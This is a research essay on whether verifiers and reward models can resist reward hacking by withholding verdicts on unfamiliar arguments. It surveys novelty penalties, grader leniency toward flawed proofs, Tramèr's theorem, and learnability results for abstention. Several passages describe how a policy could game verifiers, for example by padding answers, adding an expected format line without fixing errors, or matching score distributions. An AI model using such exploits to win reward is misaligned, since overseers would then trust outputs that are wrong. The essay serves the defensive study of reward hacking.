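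Some of the gain also seems to come from formatting. In one example, Raymond does half as much laundry as Sarah in a word problem, but the response took half of David's. The reward model ranked this response first among 1,000, and the novelty penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the signal was probably responding to the absence of a final line giving the answer in a set format, which the prompt had asked for. If so, a policy could avoid the penalty by adding that line without correcting the mistake.

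The results on BIG-Bench Hard mainly show that the reward model performed badly. Its top choice was wrong more than 98% of the time, so any other way of choosing answers would probably have been more accurate. Adding the reward model's scores to the novelty signal halved accuracy, from 22.1% to 11.0%. The novelty signal alone selected a wrong answer in more than three-quarters of cases, so it did not reliably recognise good reasoning.

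The signal can also mislead. Suppose that 95 of a policy's 100 responses to a hard problem make the same mistake, and the other five use an unusual method that works. Caution would tend to penalise the five correct responses. This would matter more in reinforcement learning, which is meant to improve the policy. A fixed predictor would pull the policy back towards its original behaviour, much as a KL penalty does. Yu and colleagues tested only best-of-n selection and did not train a policy against the detector.

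They also prove that, in a simplified linear setting, caution beats ordinary best-of-n by a margin that grows with the number of candidates. The proof assumes that the reward model is exactly right along familiar feature directions, and that all its errors lie in other directions, which have no effect on the true reward. The reward model can then be wrong only about unfamiliar features, so a large enough penalty for novelty can cover the error, as the pessimism guarantee requires. But these assumptions rule out exploits that look entirely familiar.

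### Familiar form and valid content

An argument can look familiar or unfamiliar, and either kind can be valid or invalid, which gives four cases. The last column shows what happens if a verifier judges familiar arguments and withholds its verdict on unfamiliar ones.

| Form | Content | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Valid | A textbook induction proof that the first n odd numbers add up to n² | The verifier can approve it |
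| Familiar | Invalid | A routine algebraic proof that 2 = 1, with a hidden division by zero | The detector gives no warning, so a false approval is possible |
| Unfamiliar | Valid | The 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | A withheld verdict, which counts as a false rejection |
| Unfamiliar | Invalid | An answer padded with strange material that overwhelms the judge | A withheld verdict, which blocks the exploit |

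One false proof that 2 = 1 starts from a = b, where neither is zero. Multiplying by a gives a² = ab, and subtracting b² gives a² − b² = ab − b², which factorises as (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b). Cancelling a − b leaves a + b = b. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, and dividing by b gives 2 = 1. Every line looks like ordinary school algebra, but cancelling a − b is invalid because it divides by zero. A detector that measures how usual the steps look is unlikely to flag the error.

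Automated graders make this kind of mistake. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes an induction proof with an off-by-one index error, which left a gap because the induction hypothesis no longer applied directly. A language model graded the proof 16 times and gave it the full 7 points every time, while the human grade was 5. In one of the 16 assessments, the model mentioned the slip but called it a minor typographical error. Because the grades were identical, checking for disagreement between them would not have revealed the mistake either.

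Step-by-step verifiers have trouble with plausible errors too. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), four learned verifiers were 42–68% accurate on solutions with flawed reasoning but a correct final answer. They usually detected circular reasoning (74–91%) but often failed to detect that necessary reasoning was missing (18–49%). *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces this kind of leniency partly to the training data. A wrong solution often contains many correct steps before its first serious error, so correct steps outnumber incorrect ones in the data, and verifiers learn to reward fluent, plausible steps.

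Not all verifiers show this tendency. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) found one verifier that recognised 90.8% of correct steps but only 42.9% of wrong ones, and another that recognised 93.0% of wrong steps but only 22.7% of correct ones. A novelty detector would leave many of the first verifier's false approvals in place. The second already rejects most correct steps, and withholding more verdicts would make it even less useful.

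### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps from n-dimensional complex space to itself in which each new coordinate is a polynomial in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has an inverse that is also made of polynomials.

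On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the company's AI model Claude Fable. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes it out in full. With the coordinates renamed x, y and z, the map sends (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
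- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). No inverse could send that point back to all three, so the conjecture is false.

A reader can check the three points by hand. For the second point, the last coordinate is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Finding the map was much harder. Tao notes that the determinant could have had a degree as high as 18, which would give it 1,329 non-constant coefficients that must all vanish. A general polynomial of degree seven, the highest degree in the map, has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the map. Checking it was quick enough that *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz,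 2026), which reports a machine-checked verification, is dated the same day as the announcement.

A detector trained on earlier mathematics might well have flagged this argument as unfamiliar. That would have done little harm if the verifier had withheld its verdict and a computer algebra program had then checked the determinant and the three points. Rejecting the argument would have been worse. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes how, shortly after the announcement, Claude told a user that nobody had found a counterexample and that the conjecture was still open. Claude was answering a question about the conjecture's history, not checking the map, but a verifier relying on the same outdated knowledge could confidently reject a correct argument.

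An explicit counterexample is unusually easy to check, but a long proof built on new concepts could be just as unfamiliar and take experts months to assess.

### How graders treat unconventional proofs

No study appears to have measured how often automated graders reject correct proofs for using unconventional methods, so the available evidence is indirect. Measuring this would require comparing false-rejection rates for conventional and unconventional proofs of similar difficulty.

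The closest is a small case study by Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *When LLMs Help - and Hurt - Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses*. They had OpenAI's o3-mini model and teaching assistants grade 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. The model had the instructor's solution and sometimes gave students lower marks when their approach differed significantly from that solution. It also penalised students for skipping steps when the course allowed it. Mahinpei and colleagues do not say how often either happened, and they studied only one course and one model.

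Some grading instructions are meant to prevent this. A prompt reproduced in *QED-Nano* (2026) says that the reference solution shows what is sufficient but is not the only acceptable one. The rubric in *RefGrader* (2025) also allows students to reach the required milestones by an equivalent route.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect bias against rare methods. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) points out that difficult lines of reasoning succeed less often on average, so a step-by-step verifier that predicts final success gives higher scores to easier and more common ones. This can lower a rare solution's score even when all its steps are correct and the easier approaches fail on that problem.

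Unfamiliar reasoning seems to make grading less accurate. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 224 answers by high-school students with 224 answers by language models to the same problems. Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by at least two points on 28.7% of the student answers and 12.8% of the model-written ones. Two human graders who marked 50 of the student answers never differed by that much.

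To measure familiarity, Mao and colleagues used a separate language model to estimate how predictable each next step was in the parts of answers that had lost marks. The predictability score averaged 0.11 for students and 0.33 for language models. Style did not fully explain the difference, since 89% of 72 badly graded student answers remained badly graded after the researchers rewrote them in a standard format. These results suggest that predictability can identify groups of answers on which a grader is less reliable, but they do not show that it can identify individual errors.

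The researchers reviewed 64 cases in which Gemini 3 Pro's score was far from the expert's, and found none where it had failed to recognise a valid alternative method. In all four cases they describe in detail, Gemini was too generous. One student's incomplete derivation earned 1 point out of 14 from the expert and 7 from Gemini, which praised it as an efficient alternative to the reference method.

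## When detecting bad inputs is as hard as classifying them

The case for abstention assumes that a verifier can notice a doubtful argument more easily than it can judge one. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) examines the same assumption for altered images and finds it mostly wrong. Anyone with a program that detects alterations up to a certain size could build one that classifies correctly despite alterations half as large, although the second program may be far too slow to use. Other theoretical work establishes when a program can learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs of any kind.

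### The theorem

An attacker changes an ordinary ("clean") image x into another image x̂. The distance d(x, x̂) is at most e, and the correct label stays the same. The theorem holds for any distance that is a metric. A metric is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

A classifier has to label every input. It is robust on x at distance e if it gives the correct label to every input within e of x. A detector may withhold its label. It is robust on x at distance e if it labels x correctly and, for every other input within e of x, either gives the correct label or gives no label.

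If a detector withholds its label on a clean image, that counts as a failure, but withholding on an altered image carries no penalty, however small the alteration. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes a penalty that depends on the size of the alteration.

These requirements are close to the safety and usefulness requirements for an abstaining verifier. Tramèr proves that if a detector is robust at distance e on some share of clean images, the following classifier is robust at distance e/2 on at least the same share:

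1. Run the detector on the input x̂. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it withholds, search all inputs within e/2 of x̂ for one that the detector does label, and copy that label.
3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

To see why this works, suppose that the detector is robust on x at distance e, and that x̂ is within e/2 of x. Any label from step 1 is correct, because x̂ is well within distance e. The search in step 2 always finds something, because x itself is within e/2 of x̂ and the detector labels x. The search may stop at a different input x′, but the triangle inequality gives

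d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e.

The detector's label for x′ must then be correct too, and the classifier never reaches step 3.

The theorem gives a weaker result for a detector that often abstains. If a detector never gives a wrong label but abstains on 30% of clean images, the resulting classifier has a guarantee on only the other 70%.

### Codes that detect and correct errors

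Tramèr compares the result to a standard fact about error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so that 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because the three bits no longer match, but can correct only one. To correct an error, the receiver picks the nearer of 000 and 111. This fails after two flips because 000 might have become 110, which is nearer to 111. In the theorem, clean images correspond to the valid codewords, and the classifier's search corresponds to finding the nearest one.

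Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance e/2 can be used to build a detector that is robust at distance e. The detector checks how the classifier labels every input within e/2 of x̂, and withholds its label unless all the labels agree. Suppose this detector gave a wrong label to some x̂ within e of a clean image x. The classifier would then give the same wrong label to every input within e/2 of x̂, including the midpoint between x̂ and x. But the midpoint is also within e/2 of x, so the classifier must label it correctly, which is a contradiction.

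This proof needs a halfway point, which exists when images are treated as points in space but not under every metric. The conversion also reduces accuracy on clean images to the classifier's accuracy under attack, because the detector labels a clean image only if the classifier gives the same label to everything nearby.

### What published detectors implied

The theorem lets us check claims about detection against results on classification, which are better tested. Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors on three image datasets, using a cautious estimate of each detector's robustness. One CIFAR-10 detector misclassified 5% of clean images, raised false alarms on 20%, and missed 19% of attacks. Even if these errors never fell on the same image, it would be robust on 56% of images. The theorem then implies a classifier that is robust on 56% of images at half the distance, but the best known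 classifier managed only 10% at that distance. Another CIFAR-10 detector implied a classifier that is robust on 75% of images, compared with 30% for the best known one.

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any then known, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Most papers tested their detectors only against a fixed set of attacks, not attacks designed to evade them. The theorem can't show that a given detector fails, but researchers who re-evaluated many of these detectors with stronger attacks broke them completely.

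Methods with mathematically proven robustness fit the theorem closely. One classifier was provably correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 of its 255 brightness levels. A detector had a similar guarantee on 37% of images for changes of up to 8 levels. When both limits were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. Allowing a program to withhold a label thus roughly doubled the size of attack it could handle. Researchers still propose new detectors, such as the one in *Learning to Verify* (2026), and the same check applies to any detector claimed to be robust within a given distance.

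### An argument with one altered step

The theorem needs a suitable distance, a clean original near each bad input, and unlimited time to search. A proof with one altered step appears to meet the first two conditions, because edit distance (the fewest symbols to insert, delete or replace to turn one proof into another) is a metric, and the original proof is close by.

However, the theorem also assumes that the altered input keeps the original's label. This can fail for proofs, because reversing one inequality sign can make a correct proof wrong. Suppose the verifier sensibly withholds its verdict on the altered proof. The slow classifier would search nearby inputs, find the correct original, and copy its approval to the wrong proof. If both proofs occur among ordinary inputs, no verifier can meet the definition on both. It would have to reject the wrong proof but also avoid rejecting it,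 because the definition treats it as an altered version of the correct one.

Tramèr points out a similar problem in a test of one detector on handwritten digits. The attacker was allowed to change an image by more than the average distance to the nearest image of a different digit, and so could turn one digit into another. If we measure the distance between proofs by the number of changed symbols, a valid proof can differ from an invalid one by a single symbol. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine how hard it is to notice an invalid step.

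The theorem does apply to changes that don't affect an argument's validity, such as rewording a sentence, renaming a variable, or adding or removing an irrelevant remark. These changes are all reversible, so the smallest number needed to turn one argument into another is a metric. Suppose a verifier rejects a wrong argument in its plain form, and either rejects or withholds its verdict on every version within ten changes. The theorem then implies that there is a slow verifier that rejects every version within five changes. So if a lack of data makes disguised arguments hard to classify, it will also make them hard to detect. This matters because some known reward hacks consist of little more than stock phrases and padding.

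Some natural measures of change are not metrics. Tramèr gives the example of an attack that covers part of an image with a patch, whose size doesn't obey the triangle inequality. The same is true of arguments if we measure a change by the length of the shortest passage containing all the edits. Changing the first word of a proof is then a small change, and so is changing the last word, but changing both counts as a change the length of the whole proof.

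### An argument unlike any seen before

An entirely new argument has no clean original nearby, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Even if a verifier could withhold its verdict on every such argument, it wouldn't follow that anyone could build a classifier to judge them. Abstention could help most here, provided that the verifier can tell which arguments are new.

Even for disguised arguments, the slow classifier is mainly theoretical. If a proof has 1,000 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are more than 10³⁶ ways to replace five tokens, and the classifier might have to run the detector on every resulting proof. A developer could therefore have a fast verifier that withholds its verdict on disguised arguments even if no fast verifier could judge them.

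Tramèr doubts that this matters much for images. A classifier trained on attacked images can be 100% accurate on attacked versions of its CIFAR-10 training images but much less accurate on new attacked images. This suggests that the main obstacle is a lack of data rather than a lack of computing power, and the theorem's conversion uses no extra data. It is unclear whether the same is true of arguments. An exact checker can label as many formal proofs as a developer wants to generate, but labels for informal arguments are expensive.

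*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves that, for classification, two defences of a trained model can each be converted efficiently into the other, with no limit on distance. Detection flags inputs on which the model may be wrong. Mitigation computes a new answer, but may also flag an input. A detector can be built from a mitigating program by flagging every input that the program flags or answers differently from the model. Each input has only one correct label, so if the new answer is right and the model's is wrong, the two must differ.

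The result applies to a verifier because each argument is either correct or not. But both defences, detection and mitigation, may flag inputs, so the result does not provide a way to turn an abstaining verifier into one that judges every input. It also fails for tasks such as writing a proof, where two different answers may both be right. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task of this kind for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

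Detection can also be computationally easier than learning to give the right answer. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who changes a function's output on one secret input while leaving almost all others unchanged. For decision trees of moderate size, a simple class of functions, a defender can recognise the secret input in about the time it takes to run the tree once, which is faster than learning the tree. For general circuits, fast detection is impossible under certain cryptographic assumptions. These results assume that the secret input is random. A policy in training is closer to an attacker who can choose the input, and Christiano and colleagues note that such an attacker would win too easily.

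### When novelty can be learned

A novelty detector typically learns only from familiar examples, but at test time an unknown share of its inputs comes from some other source. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call the task learnable if, given enough data, a single method can get as close as we like to the lowest possible error for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration. They prove that no method can do this if the two sources can be anything.

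One reason detection is hard is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unfamiliar ones between 0.5 and 1.5. An input of 0.7 could be either. The best guess is that it is familiar if 10% of test inputs are unfamiliar, but that it is unfamiliar if 90% are. The training data are the same in both cases, so no method can choose correctly in both.

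Fang and colleagues show that even without overlap, the task can remain unlearnable when the detector comes from a class of rules with finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way, and a finite value normally guarantees learning from examples of both kinds. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, they prove that the task without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts of limited length meet this condition, but with no other assumption, any text missing from the training data could be an unfamiliar one, so the detector could safely accept only texts it had already seen.

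Fang and colleagues conjectured that a finite VC dimension would be enough if some rule in the class separated the two sources perfectly. Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025). They also showed that the task can be impossible even when the two sources don't overlap, the detector may use any rule, and the amount of data isn't limited in advance.

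One counterexample uses rules that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one, a class with a VC dimension of only 1. Suppose the excluded number is the only unfamiliar input, and familiar inputs are spread over so many other numbers that any sample misses most of them. If a detector accepts numbers missing from its sample, it may accept the unfamiliar one, but if it refuses them, it will refuse most familiar inputs. When half of all test inputs are unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below 25% for every pair of non-overlapping sources of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

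Garov and Chaudhuri then worked out which further assumptions make the task learnable. Every row below assumes that the two sources do not overlap.

| Further assumption | Learnable with no advance limit on data? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region also has a known maximum width |
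| One source has a smooth density, with known limits on how fast it changes | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region also has a known maximum width |
| The familiar region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The familiar region is convex and the familiar data have a continuous distribution | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

If the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is known, a verifier can accept any input whose distance from some training example is less than the gap. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it accepts more of the familiar ones as the training data grows. But it can need an enormous amount of data. If the familiar inputs fill a 20-dimensional cube with sides ten times as long as the gap, covering the cube takes more than 10²¹ training examples.

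If the region of familiar inputs is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the detector can accept everything that lies between its training examples. This fails if nearly all familiar inputs lie exactly on the edge of a circle, because a polygon drawn through any number of them touches the edge only at its corners. A continuous distribution rules this case out because it gives the edge zero probability.

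The known gap is probably the most relevant assumption for a verifier, since many practical detectors measure distance in a network's features. For it to hold, an exploit would have to be far from every familiar argument in those features, but nothing forces a policy's exploits to be that far away. Networks can also give familiar and unfamiliar inputs nearly the same features, as in the cats and dogs example.

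Reducing each argument to a single novelty score creates another weakness. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends an earlier proof that different sources can produce exactly the same distribution of scores if different inputs share a score. A policy could, for example, write only the worst argument at each score and still match the score distribution of ordinary arguments.

### Learning from correct examples alone

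Novelty detection is closely related to learning a rule from positive examples only. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical result that a class of candidate rules is learnable from positive examples if and only if its closure under finite intersections has finite VC dimension. This closure contains the original rules and, for every finite group of them, the rule that accepts exactly the inputs they all accept.

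The learner accepts an input only if every candidate rule consistent with its examples would accept it. If the true rule is among the candidates, the learner never accepts anything that the true rule excludes. For example, if the true rule accepts an interval of numbers, the learner accepts everything between the smallest and largest examples. This method fails for half-planes, which accept everything on one side of a straight line. Half-planes have a VC dimension of only 3, so they are easy to learn from examples of both accepted and rejected inputs. But intersecting half-planes produces polygons with any number of sides, which can pick out any subset of points on a circle, so the class of intersections has infinite VC dimension.

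*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) reports that this obstacle remains even when at least a fixed share of all inputs is known to be positive. A mild smoothness condition on the distribution removes it. Ben-David and colleagues cite work showing that, under this condition, every class with finite VC dimension is learnable from positive examples.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply similar ideas to false statements. Their detector sees correct statements one at a time and can check whether a language model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether all the model's outputs are correct. They prove that this is exactly as hard as identifying the full set of correct statements from examples of them, which is usually impossible.

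Suppose the correct statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit, and the model produces every whole number. However many correct examples the detector is given, the next number might be the model's first error. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that correct examples never contradict a rule that is too broad.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for any countable collection of candidate sets if the detector also receives labelled wrong examples. However, their proof assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with its label. A verifier's training data do include wrong arguments, but a policy may find an exploit long before anyone labels a similar argument.

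*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) proves that a learner with positive examples can learn strictly more classes if it can also query whether inputs of its choice are positive. It can still learn fewer classes than a learner with labelled positive and negative examples. A verifier could make such queries by sending selected unfamiliar arguments to a person or an exact checker.

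## Guarantees that abstention makes possible

Even if detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them, abstention helps a great deal in some settings, including against an adversary who may submit any input. In the simplest example, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is negative below some unknown threshold and positive above it. If the training data contain negatives up to 0.4 and positives from 0.6, the threshold must lie between those values. A learner can safely label everything outside that gap and abstain inside it.

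An adversary who knows all this can put every test input at 0.5, but this only makes the learner abstain. If the learner had to answer, it would have to guess. Finding out the right answer after each guess would narrow the gap, but the adversary could always pick another point inside it and cause unlimited mistakes.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) shows that the learner rarely abstains on ordinary inputs, meaning those drawn independently from one fixed distribution. The nth ordinary input can fall in the gap between known negatives and positives only if it is the highest negative or the lowest positive of the n drawn so far. These inputs arrive in random order, so the chance of that is at most 2/n. Over a million ordinary inputs, the expected number of abstentions is therefore at most about 28. The adversary's inputs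 can't increase this number, because their labels are also correct and can only narrow the gap.

### Withholding wherever the candidates disagree

The same method works for any class of candidate rules. The learner keeps every candidate that fits all the labelled examples, gives a label where they all agree, and abstains where any two disagree. If the correct rule is in the class, it is always among the remaining candidates, so the learner never gives a wrong label, and a verifier built this way would never wrongly approve an output, whatever the policy wrote. An ensemble only roughly approximates this method, because it checks for agreement among a few candidates and the guarantee requires agreement among all of them.

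The number of abstentions depends on the class. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because they can't label two numbers in every possible way. No threshold makes the lower one positive and the higher one negative. Intervals, which are positive inside and negative outside, have a VC dimension of 2. As with novelty detection, a finite VC dimension is not enough to keep this method's abstentions low. If all the training examples so far are negative, any unseen number could still lie inside a tiny positive interval, so the candidates disagree about every new input and the learner abstains on all of them.

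Goel and colleagues cite a proof that the share of ordinary inputs on which a verifier abstains is guaranteed to shrink towards zero, whatever their distribution, only if the class of rules has a finite star number. The star number is the size of the largest set of inputs such that, for some reference rule and each input in the set, another rule in the class differs from the reference rule on that input and no other in the set. It is 2 for thresholds but infinite for intervals and most other classes of interest.

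Richer classes therefore need a learner that risks some mistakes. If the positives form up to k intervals, the learner can look at the nearest labelled number on each side, copy their label if they match, and abstain if they differ. Each mistake reveals an interval or a gap the learner had missed, so it makes at most k mistakes. The number of abstentions on ordinary inputs still grows only logarithmically with the number of those inputs.

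### Arbitrary test inputs, seen as a batch

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for every class with a finite VC dimension. The learner starts with n labelled examples from a distribution P and picks a rule h that fits them. The test batch starts as n more inputs from P, but an adversary who knows the data, the correct rule and the learner's code can replace any number of them with inputs of its choice. The learner sees the whole resulting batch, without labels, before deciding where to withhold judgement.

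No such guarantee is possible without abstention. In the threshold example, thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55 both fit the training data but assign opposite labels to the point 0.5. If the adversary fills the batch with copies of 0.5, then whichever label the learner chooses, the whole batch is wrong under one of the two thresholds.

For richer classes, abstention alone isn't enough. A learner that decides in advance where to abstain must either abstain on nearly everything or mislabel some inputs, and an adversary who finds one mislabeled input can repeat it throughout the test set. If the learner sees the test batch first, it can detect a dense cluster of inputs where it had few or no training examples.

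The algorithm, called Rejectron, uses the batch as follows:

1. Choose a rule h that fits all the labelled training examples.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training example, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet withheld.
3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, withhold on every input where they disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and label the remaining inputs with h.

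The correct rule fits the training data, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the correct rule would disagree with h on that fraction, and the algorithm could not have stopped. So at most a fraction ε of the batch gets a wrong label, whatever the adversary submits.

The limit on abstentions comes from the training examples. Rejectron never withholds on any of them, and the ordinary test inputs come from the same distribution, so it seldom withholds on those. It also runs for fewer than 1/ε rounds, because each round removes more than a share ε of the batch. For a class with VC dimension d, the share of ordinary test inputs withheld is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

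(1/n) · ((2d/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)).

With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, allowing errors on 6% of the batch limits abstention to about 6% of ordinary inputs. Allowing errors on only 1% raises that limit to 35%.

The guarantee limits errors as a share of the whole batch, not of the inputs that get a label. If a policy submitted only wrong arguments, a verifier with this guarantee could withhold judgement on 94% of them and approve the other 6%, and every approval would be wrong.

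Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better in general. For some classes, the combined rate of errors and abstentions must be at least on the order of √(d/min(m, n)), where m is the number of test inputs. Ordinary learning, with no adversary, achieves a much smaller error of about d/n.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on handwritten letters. For each letter of the alphabet, the adversary found one example that a classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies of it, each with one pixel slightly changed. These copies made up half of the test set. SelectiveNet, an earlier method that judges each example separately, withheld judgement on 24% of this test set, hardly more than the 21% it withheld on ordinary letters. The simplified method trained a second classifier to tell training examples from test examples, and withheld judgement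 on those that clearly came from the test set. With a suitable cut-off, it made few errors and withheld judgement on few ordinary letters.

The method has done less well on harder tasks. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that it performed poorly with deep networks under stronger attacks.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Goel and colleagues study a learner that must respond to each input as it arrives. In each of T rounds, the adversary either submits an input of its choice or lets an ordinary one be drawn at random, and the learner never finds out which. The learner gives a label or abstains, and then sees the correct label. A wrong label always counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary.

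They first assume that the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, though not the correct rule. For a class with VC dimension d, their algorithm makes at most about d² log T mistakes on average and withholds on at most 6d ordinary inputs, however many inputs the adversary submits. They conjectured that d² could be replaced by d. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) proved this with a simpler algorithm in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*.

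The algorithm keeps a single measure of how much remains undecided. Let V be the set of candidate rules still in play, and let ρ_k be the probability that V can label k random ordinary inputs in every possible way. The measure is

Θ(V) = ρ₀ + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d,

where ρ₀ is 1 and β is a constant that the developer chooses. For each new input, the learner works out what Θ would be if the label were positive and if it were negative. If both values exceed three-quarters of the current one, it withholds. Otherwise it gives the label with the higher value.

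When the learner makes a mistake, the correct label is the one with the lower value, so Θ shrinks to three-quarters of its size or less. Θ starts no higher than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, which limits the number of mistakes to

d · log(1 + β)/log(4/3).

Both values can stay high only if the new input belongs to unusually many of the sets that V can label in every way. For an ordinary input, this has a chance of at most 2/β. If β = T, the learner therefore abstains on at most two ordinary inputs, on average, over the whole run. With d = 10 and a million rounds, it makes at most about 480 mistakes, even if the adversary chooses nearly all the inputs and reacts to every answer.

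### When the ordinary distribution is unknown

A developer usually doesn't know the distribution of ordinary inputs, and estimating it from the stream is risky. One natural estimate of ρ₁ is the share of past inputs whose labels would become uncertain if the learner discarded that one input and its label. An adversary can push this share towards zero by submitting many copies of one input. If the learner discards one copy, the others still determine its label, so the copies increase the total without adding uncertain cases.

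Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that not knowing the distribution limits how well a learner can do, even for a class with a VC dimension of 1. They divide the stream into about √T blocks, each with its own distribution. Only one block, chosen at random, is ordinary, and the learner can't tell which. Abstentions are penalized only in that block, so each has about a 1/√T chance of being penalized. The labels are set up so that predicting one has a similar chance of being a mistake, at least until the block's single positive input appears. Over T rounds, mistakes and penalized abstentions together total at least on the order of √T, whatever the learner does.

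*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first algorithm for this setting that works for every class with a finite VC dimension. It combines the answers of a huge number of learners, each of which treats a different set of past inputs as ordinary. Over a stream of T inputs, the total number of mistakes and abstentions grows roughly as T^(3/4), so their share of the stream shrinks as T grows.

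Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT) and proved that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. They apply the same three-quarters test to a weighted count of undecided sets of past inputs, which extra copies cannot dilute as they could a share. More generally, the learner can limit mistakes to about T^α while abstaining on about dT^(1−α) ordinary inputs, for any α from 0 up to 1. With d = 10 and a million rounds, √(dT) is about 3,200 before constants, compared with the limit of 480 mistakes and two abstentions for a known distribution.

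These results assume an adversary that fixes all its inputs in advance. If the adversary can react to the learner's answers, the known guarantees cover only classes with additional structure. Linear classifiers have this structure, but their bound on mistakes includes a term that grows as p⁵, where p is the number of features.

### Why both kinds of theorem can be true

Tramèr's theorem and the guarantees above concern different tasks, as the table shows.

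| | Tramèr | Goldwasser and colleagues | Goel and colleagues, and later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error | Withholding on an ordinary input, or a wrong label anywhere within a set distance of it | Wrong labels in the batch, and abstentions on ordinary inputs | Wrong labels in the stream, and abstentions on ordinary inputs |
| What the adversary may submit | Alterations of limited size that keep the correct label | Anything | Anything |
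| Assumption about the correct rule | None | It belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension | It belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension |
| What the learner sees before deciding | One input | The whole unlabelled batch | The current input, and past inputs with their correct labels |

The threshold learner satisfies both kinds of theorem. Suppose that ordinary inputs never fall between 0.4 and 0.6, and that the adversary may move an ordinary input by up to 0.16 without changing its correct label. The learner is then a robust detector, because a moved input either keeps its label or lands in the gap, where the learner abstains. Tramèr's construction turns it into a classifier that handles moves half as large, up to 0.08. Given 0.43, the classifier searches the numbers within 0.08, finds labelled ones only at or below 0.4, and correctly answers "negative". Given 0.5, it finds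 no labelled number within range and has to guess. Tramèr's theorem does not cover this case, because no ordinary input lies within 0.08 of 0.5, but the original learner avoids an error there by abstaining.

How errors are counted also matters. Tramèr counts a wrong label near an ordinary input as an error even if no attacker finds it. Rejectron can leave such errors in place if they make up only a small part of the batch, and if an attacker submits one of them many times, the repetition makes it detectable.

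Palumbo and colleagues combine the two approaches for alterations of limited size. They use Tramèr's method to turn a classifier into a detector, but choose the classifier after seeing the test batch. In theory, this tolerates alterations three times as large as using the batch alone would, though their search may fail to find a suitable classifier. In tests on CIFAR-10, their practical version succeeded on 73.9% of images under attack, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the time. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because withholding judgement on an altered image counted as a success.

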